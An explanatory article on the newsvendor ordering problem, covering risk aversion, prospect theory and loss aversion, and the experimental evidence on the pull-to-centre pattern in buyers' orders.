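# How loss aversion and probability weighting change the quantity a buyer orders when demand is uncertain

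## The ordering problem and two theories of choice, 1951 to 1995

The newsvendor problem is a model of buying under uncertainty. A buyer chooses one order quantity before a single selling period, knowing how likely each level of demand is but not which will occur. Unsold stock loses most or all of its value, and a buyer who orders too little loses sales because the period ends before a second delivery could arrive. The name refers to a newspaper seller who must decide in the morning how many copies to take for the day.

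Many buyers must order before they know demand. Fashion retailers order well ahead of a season, and computer makers commit to production runs of models that will soon be obsolete. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, report that IBM produced $700 million of excess stock in its ValuePoint line one year, and in another year made too few Aptiva computers and lost more than $100 million in potential revenue. They add that such cases do not prove bad judgement, because the best order given what is known in advance is rarely the one that looks best once demand is known.

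According to Herweg (2012), in *The Expectation-Based Loss-Averse Newsvendor*, Edgeworth first analysed what is now called the newsvendor problem in 1888, when he asked how much cash a bank should hold. Arrow, Harris and Marschak derived the now standard solution in 1951. Their solution assumes a buyer who cares only about average profit. Expected utility theory allows for a buyer who dislikes risk. Prospect theory, which psychologists developed from observed choices, allows for a buyer who reacts to gains and losses rather than to total wealth, and who gives a 1% chance more than 1% of the weight of a certainty.

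### The benchmark order

Write q for the order quantity, p for the selling price of a unit, c for its cost and s for its salvage value, the amount that an unsold unit still fetches at the end of the period. Price exceeds cost, and cost exceeds salvage value. Demand is random with a known distribution F, so that F(x) is the probability that demand is x or less. If demand turns out to be x, profit is

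π(q, x) = (p − s) · min(q, x) − (c − s) · q

Suppose the buyer has settled on q units and considers one more. The extra unit sells only if demand exceeds q, which happens with probability 1 − F(q), and it then earns p − c. With probability F(q) it stays on the shelf and loses c − s. Adding units pays as long as the expected earning exceeds the expected loss, and the buyer should stop where the two are equal:

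(p − c) · [1 − F(q)] = (c − s) · F(q)

Solving for F(q) gives

F(q) = (p − c)/(p − s)

The right-hand side, called the critical fractile, is the probability of meeting all demand that maximizes expected profit. The order that satisfies the equation is the benchmark order. If the buyer also pays a shortage penalty b for each unit of unmet demand, selling the extra unit saves b as well as earning p − c, and the fractile becomes (p − c + b)/(p − s + b).

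The parameters of Schweitzer and Cachon's first experiment illustrate the formula. The price is 12, unsold units are worthless, there is no shortage penalty, and demand is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 300, with a mean of 150. When a unit costs 3, the critical fractile is 9/12, or 75%, and the benchmark order is 225. When a unit costs 9, the fractile is 3/12, or 25%, and the benchmark order is 75. A product is high-margin if its fractile is above one half and low-margin if it is below one half. When the demand distribution is symmetric, the benchmark order is above mean demand for a high-margin product and below it for a low-margin product.

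At the benchmark, the buyer faces the same downside on both products. Each order costs 675, the most the buyer can lose, and breaks even at sales of 56.25 units, so each has an 18.75% chance of making a loss. The maximum profit is 2,025 for the high-margin product and 225 for the low-margin one, and the expected profits are 1,012.50 and 112.50. Ordering mean demand instead reduces expected profit by 11% when the unit cost is 3 and to zero when it is 9.

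### The risk-averse buyer

Under expected utility theory, a person assigns a utility to each possible level of final wealth, weights it by its probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. If utility rises in a straight line with wealth, maximising expected utility is the same as maximising expected profit, so the buyer orders the benchmark quantity. If each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before, the buyer is risk averse.

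Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Schlesinger (1995), in *The Risk-Averse (and Prudent) Newsboy*, showed that without a shortage penalty, a risk-averse buyer orders less than the benchmark, whatever the margin. An extra unit sells only when demand exceeds q, in which case the buyer has also sold everything else and earned the most that order allows. It goes unsold when demand is low and the buyer is poorer. A risk-averse person values extra money more when poorer, so the loss on an unsold unit matters more than an equal gain on a sold one.

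One factor captures the effect. Let m be the average marginal utility of money across the demands that leave the unit unsold, divided by marginal utility when everything sells. For a risk-averse buyer m is greater than 1, and the condition for the best order becomes

F(q) = (p − c)/[(p − c) + m · (c − s)]

The buyer orders as if each leftover unit cost m times its actual cost. When m is 1, the formula reduces to the critical fractile.

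To see the size of the effect, take a buyer with the utility function u(x) = −e^(−x/1000), where e is the base of natural logarithms. Such a buyer would accept an even chance of winning 1,000 only if the possible loss were below about 490. In the running example this buyer orders about 153 units of the high-margin product instead of 225, and about 57 of the low-margin product instead of 75. Both orders fall. This matters for everything that follows, because the experiments that began in 2000 found average orders for low-margin products above the benchmark, which risk aversion cannot produce in this setting. (A large shortage penalty can break the rule. Very high demand is then a bad outcome in its own right, and a bigger order insures against it.)

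A rise in the selling price can also lower the order. Wang, Webster and Suresh (2009), in *Would a risk-averse newsvendor order less at a higher selling price?*, showed that under fairly general conditions the order of a risk-averse buyer falls with the price once the price has passed a threshold, and that it can become arbitrarily small. The buyer with the exponential utility function above, facing a unit cost of 3, behaves in this way:

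| Selling price | Benchmark order | Order of the risk-averse buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 150 | 121 |
| 12 | 225 | 153 |
| 24 | 262.5 | 139 |
| 48 | 281 | 103 |

A higher price raises the reward for selling one more unit, which favours a larger order. It also makes the buyer much richer when demand is high, but no better off on a day with no customers. This widens the gap between good and bad days, which increases m. For the buyer who holds 153 units, doubling the price from 12 to 24 multiplies the earning on an extra sale by 2.3 (from 9 to 21) but multiplies m by about 3.6 (from 2.9 to 10.5). The increase in m outweighs the higher earning, so the buyer cuts the order.

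A higher unit cost can also raise the order, because it makes the buyer poorer at every level of demand, and a poorer buyer may be more willing to take risks. Eeckhoudt, Gollier and Schlesinger found that risk aversion alone leaves the direction of many such effects ambiguous, and that further restrictions on preferences are needed to settle it. Herweg names one such restriction, that partial relative risk aversion (roughly, aversion to scaling up a stake) should be decreasing. It is hard to say how serious a defect this ambiguity is. Few people would expect a shopkeeper to stock less of a product because it had become more profitable, but that example requires a strongly risk-averse buyer, and the mathematics is correct.

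### Prospect theory in its cumulative form

In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) criticised expected utility theory as a description of how people choose and offered an alternative. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) published cumulative prospect theory, the version that most later work on ordering adopts. It differs from expected utility theory in its account of what people value and how they use probabilities.

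People, in this theory, value changes. They judge each outcome by its distance from a reference point, the outcome from which they count gains and losses. Writing x for that distance, the value function is

v(x) = x^δ for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^δ for losses (x < 0)

The exponent δ lies between 0 and 1 and produces diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Value is therefore concave for gains, which makes people cautious, and convex for losses, which inclines them to gamble. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion as the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, so λ = 1 means no loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman allow separate exponents for gains and losses, but their median estimates of the two are equal. Using a single exponent also means that λ does not depend on whether amounts are in cents or dollars.

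Evidence that people don't weight outcomes by their plain probabilities comes from choices such as those Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers. The payments depended on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones share index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a prospect that paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The second problem changed only the first case, in which both options now paid nothing. Because the change was the same for both options, expected utility theory requires the same preference in both problems, but 77% chose the option with the chance of $75,000 in the second. People value removing a small risk of getting nothing much more when it makes the payment certain than when the outcome remains uncertain.

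A probability weighting function w describes this pattern. Tversky and Kahneman used the form

w(P) = P^γ/[P^γ + (1 − P)^γ]^(1/γ)

where P is a probability, with one γ for gains and another for losses. When γ is 1 the function leaves probabilities alone. When it is moderately below 1, small probabilities receive too much weight and moderate and large ones too little, and the curve is steep near impossibility and near certainty and flat between them.

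The 1979 theory applied such a function to the probability of each outcome separately. That works for a gamble with two prizes but fails for a buyer who faces hundreds of possible demands. If demand can take 300 equally likely values, each has a probability of 0.0033. The function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains gives each value a weight of about 0.029, so the weights add up to almost 9. Rescaling the weights would correct their sum, but weighting each probability separately can also make the theory predict that a person will prefer an option that is worse in every respect, unless a separate step removes such options first.

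The cumulative version avoids both difficulties by applying w to the probability of doing at least this well, or at least this badly. For a gain, the decision weight is w⁺(probability of this outcome or a better one) minus w⁺(probability of a strictly better one). For a loss, it is w⁻(probability of this outcome or a worse one) minus w⁻(probability of a strictly worse one). The superscripts mark the separate functions for gains and losses. The value of the whole gamble is the sum of each outcome's value times its decision weight. For a continuous quantity such as profit, where X is the distance from the reference point, the sum becomes

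V = ∫₀^∞ w⁺(Pr[v(X) > y]) dy − ∫₀^∞ w⁻(Pr[v(X) < −y]) dy

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the method with a die. The player receives the number shown, in dollars, if it is even, and pays it if it is odd. The possible results are −5, −3, −1, 2, 4 and 6, each with probability 1/6. The weight on winning 6 is w⁺(1/6). The weight on winning 4 is w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), because the chance of winning at least 4 is 1/3 and the chance of winning more than 4 is 1/6. The table shows the calculation for the whole gamble, using their median parameter estimates: δ = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

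| Result | Probability | Decision weight | Value v | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.155 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.329 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.156 |
| −1 | 0.167 | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.235 |
| −3 | 0.167 | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.702 |
| −5 | 0.167 | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.140 |

The total is −1.44, so a person with these parameters turns the game down, even though it pays 50 cents on average. Loss aversion causes the refusal, since the total would be +0.27 with λ at 1 and the other parameters unchanged. The best and worst results receive more than twice the weight of those in the middle, although all six are equally likely. For a buyer, the extremes are the days when everything sells and the days when almost nothing does, so weighting can change an order even without loss aversion. The weights add up to 0.87 rather than 1, which the theory allows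 for gambles that mix gains with losses because it has separate weighting functions for the two.

### How large the parameters are, and how much people differ

The 1992 figures come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who attended three one-hour sessions for a flat payment of $25. On a computer, each student chose between a gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. A second, finer series then narrowed down the amount at which the preference switched. A 5% chance of winning $100 was worth $14 to the median student, and a 95% chance was worth $78. In other questions, the students faced an even chance of losing a given amount, and their answers showed what possible gain would make the gamble acceptable. The median was $101 for a loss of $50 and $202 for a loss of $100. The gain had to be about twice the loss, which is in line with the coefficient of 2.25.

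Researchers have used 2.25 ever since, often without considering that it came from 25 students. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, gathered 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. Their mean is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The early figure is therefore somewhat too high as an average.

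The estimates behind this average vary widely. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021, working-paper version) reports a median of 1.69 when each set of estimates is counted once, and individual estimates from 0.04 to above 23. Part of the variation comes from how studies summarise individual results. Studies that report the mean across individuals average 2.95, compared with 1.83 for those that report the median, because a few extremely loss-averse people pull up the mean. Narrower collections give lower figures. A 2014 analysis of brand choice by Neumann and Böckenholt found 1.49 to 1.73, depending on the model. In 2018, Walasek and colleagues re-estimated a single version of the theory on the raw data of 17 articles and found 1.31. The 2021 paper also tests whether journals have favoured high estimates. Estimates from unpublished studies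 are about 0.27 lower, a difference that could be due to chance, and it finds no bias large enough to eliminate loss aversion.

A sharper challenge is that many people may not be loss averse. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) report three surveys with real payments on representative samples of the US population, 3,000 people in total. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that included a possible loss and had a negative expected value. Earlier studies, mostly of students in laboratories, had put the loss-averse share at 70 to 90%. The surveys appear to have measured a real attitude. In the version published in 2025, Chapman and colleagues report that people's attitude to losses is about as stable over time as measured risk aversion and better predicts behaviour outside the survey. Loss-tolerant people were more likely to have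 gambled recently and held more of their assets in stocks.

Across studies, Brown and colleagues found somewhat greater loss aversion (a higher λ) in general-population samples than among students. The way people are asked probably matters as well. In five studies with 2,001 participants, Zeif and Yechiam (2022) found no loss aversion for small amounts, such as most ordering experiments pay, when they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion* lists their work in an atlas of replication studies.

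*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) also combthe evidence on the other parameters, using 812 estimates from 166 papers. The average exponent is about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, which implies much more curvature than the 0.88 of 1992. Average sensitivity to probability is 0.68, where 1 would mean no distortion. Almost any future study is expected to find a value below 1, but how far below is much harder to predict. The recorded features of a study, such as its country or its subjects, explain only about a fifth of the variation in this parameter. The best single predictor was the method of asking, which is awkward for a theory that treats the parameters as traits of the person.

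For the ordering problem, a λ of about 2 is a reasonable average, but it describes individual buyers poorly because a group will probably include some with λ well above 2 and some at or below 1. A model that assigns 2.25 to every buyer assumes that they are all equally loss averse, which the data do not establish.

### The reference point

Even if a buyer's δ, λ and γ are known exactly, the best order also depends on what counts as a gain. Suppose the buyer has ordered 225 units at a cost of 3 each and demand turns out to be 100, so profit is 525. That is a gain of 525 relative to the buyer's wealth before the order, but a loss of 487.50 relative to the average profit from such an order, 1,012.50, and a loss of 375 relative to the 900 that an order of exactly 100 units would have earned. With the 1992 parameters, the same profit has a value of about +248 under the first comparison and about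 −522 under the second.

The choice of reference point also changes which order is best. Schweitzer and Cachon take current wealth as the natural reference point and distinguish three cases. If every possible outcome is a gain, the buyer is in the concave part of the value function, behaves like a risk-averse person and orders less than the benchmark. If every outcome is a loss, the buyer is in the convex part and orders more. If both gains and losses are possible, the order can be above or below the benchmark.

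The running example shows the reversal with a single value function. The unit cost is still 3, the exponent is still 0.88, and probabilities are unweighted. One buyer compares every result with a loss of 900, the cost of 300 units when none of them sells. No order up to 300 can do worse, so this buyer sees only gains, and the best order is about 220, below the benchmark of 225. Another buyer compares every result with a profit of 2,700, the margin on 300 units when all of them sell. This buyer sees only losses, and the best order is about 232, above the benchmark. The differences are small because an exponent of 0.88 curves the value function only slightly and because λ has no effect when a buyer sees only gains or only losses. When the reference point lies inside the range of possible profits, as current wealth does here for any positive order, loss aversion also affects the order, and the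 effects can be much larger.

Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged this gap, writing that no formal theory of framing was available. Framing is the phase of their theory in which a person forms a picture of the options and their outcomes, and the formulas apply to the valuation phase that follows. The gap does little harm in a laboratory gamble, because the experimenter labels the gains and losses on the screen. About three-quarters of the estimates that Brown and colleagues collected set the reference point at zero, and only 3.4% set it at what the person expected. A buyer ordering stock isn't told which outcomes are gains and which are losses. Herweg therefore objects that when the modeller chooses the reference point from outside the model, the predicted order depends crucially on that choice.

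## The first experiments: orders drawn towards average demand, from 2000

By the late 1990s the standard solution to the newsvendor problem was almost fifty years old, but hardly anyone had checked what people actually order. Schweitzer and Cachon could cite only scattered evidence. In 1969 Carlson and O'Keefe ran a production-scheduling experiment that included the problem as part of a larger task, and subjects made "almost every kind of mistake". In 1996 Fisher and Raman applied an ordering algorithm to a fashion manufacturer and raised profits by about 60% compared with the managers' own decisions. The managers had systematically ordered less than the algorithm. Risk aversion would explain that, but so would many other things, and a study of one firm can't show what the same managers would have ordered for a low-margin product.

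### The first experiment

Schweitzer and Cachon recruited 34 students from an MBA course in operations management at Duke University. Each student placed 30 computerized orders for an invented product called a wodget, 15 at a unit cost of 3 and 15 at a unit cost of 9. A computer program chose at random which cost came first. Price, salvage value and demand were the same as in the running example, so the benchmark orders were 225 at the lower cost and 75 at the higher. Money amounts were in francs, an experimental currency. The students did not know the number of rounds or the price and cost in later rounds.

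Before ordering, participants could look up the whole distribution of profit for any quantity, as a table or a graph, along with the break-even level of sales and the chance of reaching it. After each round, they saw the demand, their profit and a record of all their earlier rounds.

A computer error spoiled one student's data. The other 33 ordered an average of 176.68 units of the high-margin product and 134.06 units of the low-margin one. Each average lies between mean demand, 150, and the benchmark, and is much too far from the benchmark for chance to explain the gap. This tendency to order too little of high-margin products and too much of low-margin ones is called the pull-to-centre pattern. It appeared in the students' first orders, which averaged 178.25 for those who began with the high-margin product and 139.62 for those who began with the low-margin one.

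Average orders did not change significantly as students gained experience over the rounds, and about 64% of the time a student repeated their previous order. Three students began the low-margin rounds by ordering 75, the best possible order, but two of them later raised it.

The cost of these errors depends heavily on the margin. When demand is uniform between 0 and 300 and the price is 12, expected profit is

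E[π] = 12 · (q − q²/600) − c · q

so an order that misses the benchmark by d units gives up 0.02 · d². The average high-margin order was 48 units too low, which costs about 47 out of a possible 1,012.50. The average low-margin order was 59 units too high, which costs about 70 out of a possible 112.50. Schweitzer and Cachon put the declines at 5% and 61%. (They print expected profits of 675 and 75 at the benchmark, two-thirds of what the formula gives, but this hardly affects the percentages.)

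Those figures are for a hypothetical student who always places the average order. Real students differed from one another, which raises the average loss because the loss grows with the square of the error. Including the spread in the students' own average orders (a standard deviation of about 42 units at the high margin and 28 at the low one) brings the losses to roughly 8% and 76%. Hupman and Zhang (2019), in *Simulating Profit Loss in Behavioral Newsvendor Problems*, also found in a simulation that buyers lose more profit the more they vary around a given average order.

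The incentives were weak because Schweitzer and Cachon paid only one student, picked at random, at 300 francs to the dollar. Placing the average orders instead of the benchmark orders in all 30 rounds reduced the expected winnings of a student who was picked by about $5.80, or 17 cents after accounting for the one-in-34 chance of being picked. A student might reasonably not have thought hard about the orders. But later experiments that paid every subject found the same pattern, so low stakes cannot be the whole explanation.

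### What the first experiment ruled out

The low-margin orders are the puzzling ones, because a buyer who dislikes risk or losing money should not prefer 134 units to 75. An order of 134 units at a cost of 9 each breaks even only if about 101 sell, so it loses money in a third of rounds. An order of 75 loses money in less than a fifth of rounds and earns more on average.

Most simple accounts of what buyers want can't explain why they order too little of a high-margin product and too much of a low-margin one, because these accounts predict errors in the same direction for both. A buyer who is risk averse, hates waste or undervalues missed sales orders too little whether the margin is high or low. So does a buyer who is loss averse but otherwise values every dollar equally. A buyer who is risk seeking or hates running out of stock orders too much in both cases. Some mixture of these motives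 could produce the observed pattern, but only if the motives for ordering less dominated at the high margin and the motives for ordering more dominated at the low margin.

Prospect theory is more flexible because its full value function allows orders to deviate from the benchmark in either direction when both gains and losses are possible, as they are with demand between 1 and 300. Schweitzer and Cachon wrote that the theory could account for the first experiment. The results also left two other explanations open. Buyers might want to reduce the gap between the order and actual demand, or they might start from mean demand and adjust too little. Schweitzer and Cachon suggested that prospect theory might also explain why low-margin orders were further from the benchmark, if people seek risk among losses more strongly than they avoid it among gains.

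Later accounts often leave out this distinction and treat the pull-to-centre pattern as the evidence against prospect theory. Hupman and Zhang, for instance, say that Schweitzer and Cachon showed the theory does not explain the pattern well, but they don't say which experiment showed this. Schweitzer and Cachon's abstract probably contributed to this, since it lists prospect theory among the explanations that the results contradict and does not separate the two experiments. In the discussion at the end of the paper, they write more precisely that the theory can explain some of the data but not all.

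Even so, the results of the first experiment were consistent with the theory only in a general form. If the reference point is zero profit, probabilities are undistorted, the exponent is 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the loss aversion coefficient (λ) is 2.25, the best orders are about 196 for the high-margin product and 44 for the low-margin product. The second is below the benchmark, whereas the average low-margin order was above it. With the other assumptions unchanged, λ would have to be about 3.8 to match the average high-margin order and about 0.17 to match the average low-margin order. The lower value would mean that a loss hurts far less than an equal gain pleases. No single value of λ fits both averages. A different exponent for losses or a different reference point might still have done so, so Schweitzer and Cachon needed another test.

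### The second experiment

They solved this by raising demand until nobody could lose money. They recruited 44 second-year MBA students, none of whom had taken part before. All had attended a two-hour class on the newsvendor problem the previous year, where the teacher explained the optimal order. The computer assigned 20 of them to the old demand range and 24 to a range of 901 to 1,200. The price and the two unit costs stayed the same. In the higher range, mean demand is about 1,050 and the benchmark orders are 1,125 and 975.

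The worst possible result in the higher range comes from ordering 1,200 units at a cost of 9 each and selling only 901. Sales then bring in 10,812 and the stock costs 10,800, leaving a profit of 12. Every outcome is therefore a gain relative to zero, and a buyer who sees only gains should order less than the benchmark at both margins.

The reduction depends on the curvature of the value function, but it is very small. With an exponent of 0.88, the best orders are about 1,124 and 974. With 0.67, the average for gains in the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, they are about 1,122 and 972. The value function is almost straight in this range because profits are large relative to their variation.

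The 24 students ordered an average of 1,092.55 units in the high-margin condition and 1,021.81 in the low-margin condition. The high-margin average is 32 units below the benchmark, but under the theory it should be only one to three units below. The low-margin average is 47 units above the benchmark, but under the theory it should not be above it. Both differences are statistically significant. The 20 students in the old range ordered an average of 186.88 and 142.17 units, close to the averages in the first experiment, so the class had not corrected the problem, though a year had passed and some of them had perhaps forgotten it. Orders again showed no significant trend over the rounds.

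Prospect theory could produce the pull-to-centre pattern only when both gains and losses were possible, but the pattern persisted when losses were removed. Operations researchers took this as a refutation of the theory, and the view lasted. Nagarajan and Shechter (2014) wrote that the theory "cannot explain the consistent empirical findings". Long and Nasiry (2015), in *Prospect Theory Explains Newsvendor Behavior*, described this as the current understanding in their field before arguing against it.

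The inference depends on two assumptions. One is that buyers measure gains and losses from zero profit, but a buyer who cannot lose money may well measure them from a different profit level. For the low-margin product in the higher range, an order of 901 units is certain to sell out and earns 2,703. If a buyer regards that sum as already secured but orders 975 units, and demand is 901, the profit is 2,037 and the buyer feels a loss of 666. Losses are then possible again, so the prediction of under-ordering no longer follows.

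The other assumption is that buyers use the true probabilities. Schweitzer and Cachon tested the value function without the weighting function. Weighting changes the best order even when every outcome is a gain, and the direction of the change depends on the margin and the shape of the weighting function. The second experiment therefore rejects the combination of a concave value function for gains, a reference point of zero and true probabilities, but it does not show which of the three is wrong.

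### Replications

The pattern itself has held up very well. In 2021 Davis and Flicker repeated the first experiment at Cornell University (*Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”*), and Katok and Hyndman repeated it at the University of Texas at Dallas. The experiment was one of ten well-known ones that Davis, Flicker and colleagues selected, with advice from other researchers in the field, for *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (2023).

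Each site recruited 40 people, all MBA students except two in Dallas, who were on another master's programme. Davis and Flicker kept the original instructions with small changes, moved the task to new software, and read the demand in each round off the graphs in the original paper, so that the new subjects faced nearly the same sequence as the original ones. They paid slightly better, at 200 francs to the dollar, and paid two subjects in each wave of recruitment instead of one. They registered the hypothesis in advance.

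The Cornell students ordered an average of 196.29 units at the high margin and 131.31 at the low one. The Dallas averages were 177.51 and 134.50, each within a unit of the results from 2000. The high-margin orders at Cornell differed most from the original results. They were about 20 units closer to the benchmark but still clearly too low. The project's page on Schweitzer and Cachon lists the finding as fully replicated. Neither site repeated the second experiment, on which the argument against prospect theory depends.

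Other researchers had already found this pull towards average demand many times with different designs. Bostian, Holt and Smith (2008) replicated it in *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect*, and it persisted when they raised the payoffs. Davis and Flicker also cite Bolton and Katok, who found it in 2008 over 100 rounds, with only three possible orders, and with feedback on what the other orders would have earned.

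Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2022), in *Pull-to-center is not just for newsvendors*, had 52 students at the University of Alabama place orders for 100 rounds, half at a high margin and half at a low one, and paid all of them according to their results. Demand lay between 0 and 100. The students ordered 53.92 on average when the benchmark was 75, and 42.67 when it was 25. Another 52 students played a game with the same payoffs and probabilities but no stock, in which a seller sets a price and pays a penalty if it is above an unknown limit. Their averages were 51.56 and 41.30, not significantly different from the buyers'. Explanations that depend on a dislike of waste or of empty shelves do not easily explain this similarity, but prospect theory predicts it because it uses only payoffs and probabilities.

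Over 100 rounds, orders in Brokesova and colleagues' experiment did move towards the benchmark, by about 7 units at the high margin and 3 at the low one, so the claim that people do not learn needs more qualification. At that rate, reaching the benchmark would take hundreds of rounds. In a later study, *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, the same three researchers gave subjects far more experience by running the task in nearly continuous time. The pull towards average demand then shrank greatly and perhaps disappeared. Repeated feedback on the same order seemed to help more than the freedom to try many different ones. That makes sense, because a single round is a very noisy guide to whether an order was good, and 15 rounds are not much better.

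The pattern also appears when unsold stock keeps its value. In *Inventory management with carryover in the laboratory*, Boulu-Reshef and Holt (2025) let subjects carry all leftover units into the next period and charged them for holding stock. They varied the charge so that the best stock level was either 75 or 25, with demand again between 0 and 100. In the second half of each set of 24 periods, average stock was 13 units too low when the best level was 75 and 12.8 units too high when it was 25. The subjects knew only the range of demand and had to learn its distribution from experience, which made the task harder than the newsvendor problem. Some of the error may therefore come from not knowing the odds.

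### Is the pull stronger at low margins?

In the first experiment, the students' low-margin orders were further from the benchmark than their high-margin orders. It matters whether this difference is real, because prospect theory might predict it and neither of the explanations Schweitzer and Cachon favoured does. When they compared how far students had adjusted from mean demand towards the benchmark, the difference between margins was statistically significant in the second experiment but not in the first.

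The table gives the pull as a percentage of the distance from the benchmark to mean demand, so 0% means the average order was at the benchmark and 100% means it was at mean demand.

| Experiment | Average high-margin order (benchmark) | Average low-margin order (benchmark) | Pull, high margin | Pull, low margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer and Cachon, first experiment | 176.68 (225) | 134.06 (75) | 64% | 79% |
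| Second experiment, demand 1 to 300 | 186.88 (225) | 142.17 (75) | 51% | 90% |
| Second experiment, demand 901 to 1,200 | 1,092.55 (1,125) | 1,021.81 (975) | 43% | 62% |
| Davis and Flicker, Cornell | 196.29 (225) | 131.31 (75) | 38% | 75% |
| Davis and Flicker, Dallas | 177.51 (225) | 134.50 (75) | 63% | 79% |
| Brokesova and colleagues | 53.92 (75) | 42.67 (25) | 84% | 71% |

All the experiments that used Schweitzer and Cachon's program or a copy of it show a stronger pull at the low margin. In the Alabama experiment the pull was stronger at the high margin, although the difference is not significant for the ordering task alone. Yang and Cai (2022), in *Revisiting the Causes of the Pull-to-Centre Effect*, found a much larger difference in the same direction as Alabama among 23 students in China, who ordered an average of 45.12 when the benchmark was 75 and 35.56 when it was 25. The first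 average is below the mean demand of 50, so it does not strictly fit the pull-to-centre pattern. With so few subjects, the result is weak evidence.

Hupman and Zhang pooled 81 average orders from 21 papers and fitted each as a weighted sum of mean demand and the benchmark. The weight on mean demand was 0.68 at high margins and 0.44 at low ones, the reverse of what Schweitzer and Cachon found. For the running example, their equations give orders of about 179 at the high margin and 110 at the low one. The exact weights deserve some caution because mean demand ranged from about 25 to 5,000 across the experiments, and a regression on raw quantities gives the large-scale experiments most of the influence.

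The best evidence comes from *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019), which combined 24 papers. The pull-to-centre pattern was very stable across studies, but the difference in pull between high and low margins varied significantly. Three design features helped to predict the size and direction of this difference: how likely subjects were to make a loss, how the experimenter presented the cost of ordering too little, and whether subjects had a decision support system. Zhang and Siemsen confirmed the role of these features in an experiment of their own. They concluded that the difference comes mostly from experimental design, and much less from a fixed trait of human behaviour.

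In Schweitzer and Cachon's first experiment, an order equal to the mean demand of 150 loses money 12.5% of the time at the high margin and 37.5% of the time at the low one. This difference should not affect buyers who pay attention only to quantities, starting from 150 and adjusting too little. Zhang and Siemsen's result suggests that it does affect orders, but that is not yet evidence that buyers weigh losses as prospect theory describes.

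## Loss aversion and the order quantity, 2000 to 2013

Suppose a buyer values money linearly, uses the true probabilities, and differs from a profit maximiser only in giving losses extra weight. How far this buyer's order departs from the profit maximiser's depends on which results count as losses. In the paper reporting their experiments, Schweitzer and Cachon counted any negative profit as a loss. Herweg later counted any profit below what the same order could have earned.

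### Losses measured from zero profit

The buyer counts a positive profit at face value and multiplies a negative one by λ, which is greater than 1. An order of q units breaks even when sales reach

d = (c − s) · q/(p − s)

In the running example, d is a quarter of the order when a unit costs 3 and three-quarters of it when a unit costs 9. If demand falls short of d, the buyer loses money. The value of an order is therefore its expected profit plus an extra charge for the results below break-even:

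V(q) = E[π(q, x)] + (λ − 1) · ∫₀^d π(q, x) f(x) dx

Here f is the density of demand, the rate at which F rises. Every profit inside the integral is negative, so the second term lowers the value of the order.

Now add one unit. Expected profit changes by (p − c) − (p − s)F(q), as it does for any buyer. Inside the integral, every result gets worse by c − s, because on days when demand is below break-even the extra unit never sells. The break-even point also moves up slightly, but this has no effect at the margin because profit at that point is zero. The best order satisfies

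(p − c) − (p − s)F(q) − (λ − 1)(c − s)F(d) = 0

The first term is the margin on the extra unit if it sells. The second corrects for the days when the unit does not sell and brings in s instead of p. The third, the only term that contains λ, is the additional pain of paying for an unsold unit on a day that already shows a loss.

The buyer loses money only when demand is weak, and an extra unit then adds to the loss. Loss aversion therefore gives more weight to the cost of unsold units but not to the profit from sold ones. At the benchmark the first two terms cancel and what remains is negative, so the buyer gains by ordering less. Schweitzer and Cachon proved that the best order is below the benchmark and falls further as λ rises.

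Their theorem holds at every margin, as long as the benchmark order could lose money. The buyer could not lose money in their second experiment, so F(d) is zero, λ drops out of the condition, and the model predicts that the buyer orders the benchmark quantity.

When demand is uniform between 0 and 300 and unsold units are worthless, the condition has a simple solution:

q = benchmark order/[1 + (λ − 1) · (c/p)²]

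With the loss-aversion coefficient λ at 2.25, the buyer orders about 209 units of the high-margin product instead of 225, which lowers expected profit by about 5 from its maximum of 1,012.50. For the low-margin product, the buyer orders about 44 units instead of 75, which lowers expected profit by about 19 from its maximum of 112.50.

The two benchmark orders carry the same risk, but the low-margin order falls much more because dropping one unit saves 9 when demand is low, compared with only 3 for the high-margin product. Moving a given distance from the benchmark reduces expected profit by the same amount for both products.

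Loss aversion also makes the order depend on fixed charges such as rent, because they raise break-even sales. A profit maximiser ignores these charges when choosing a quantity. In the model of *Coordinating a Supply Chain with a Loss-Averse Retailer and Effort Dependent Demand*, a fixed cost of sales effort also raises break-even sales. In the running example, a fixed charge of 60 per period lowers the low-margin order from 44 to about 41, and a fixed payment of 60 to the buyer raises it to about 47. Choi (2018), in *A Loss-Averse Newsvendor with Cap-and-Trade Carbon Emissions Regulation*, similarly found that a larger free allowance of emission permits raises a loss-averse firm's order but not a profit maximiser's.

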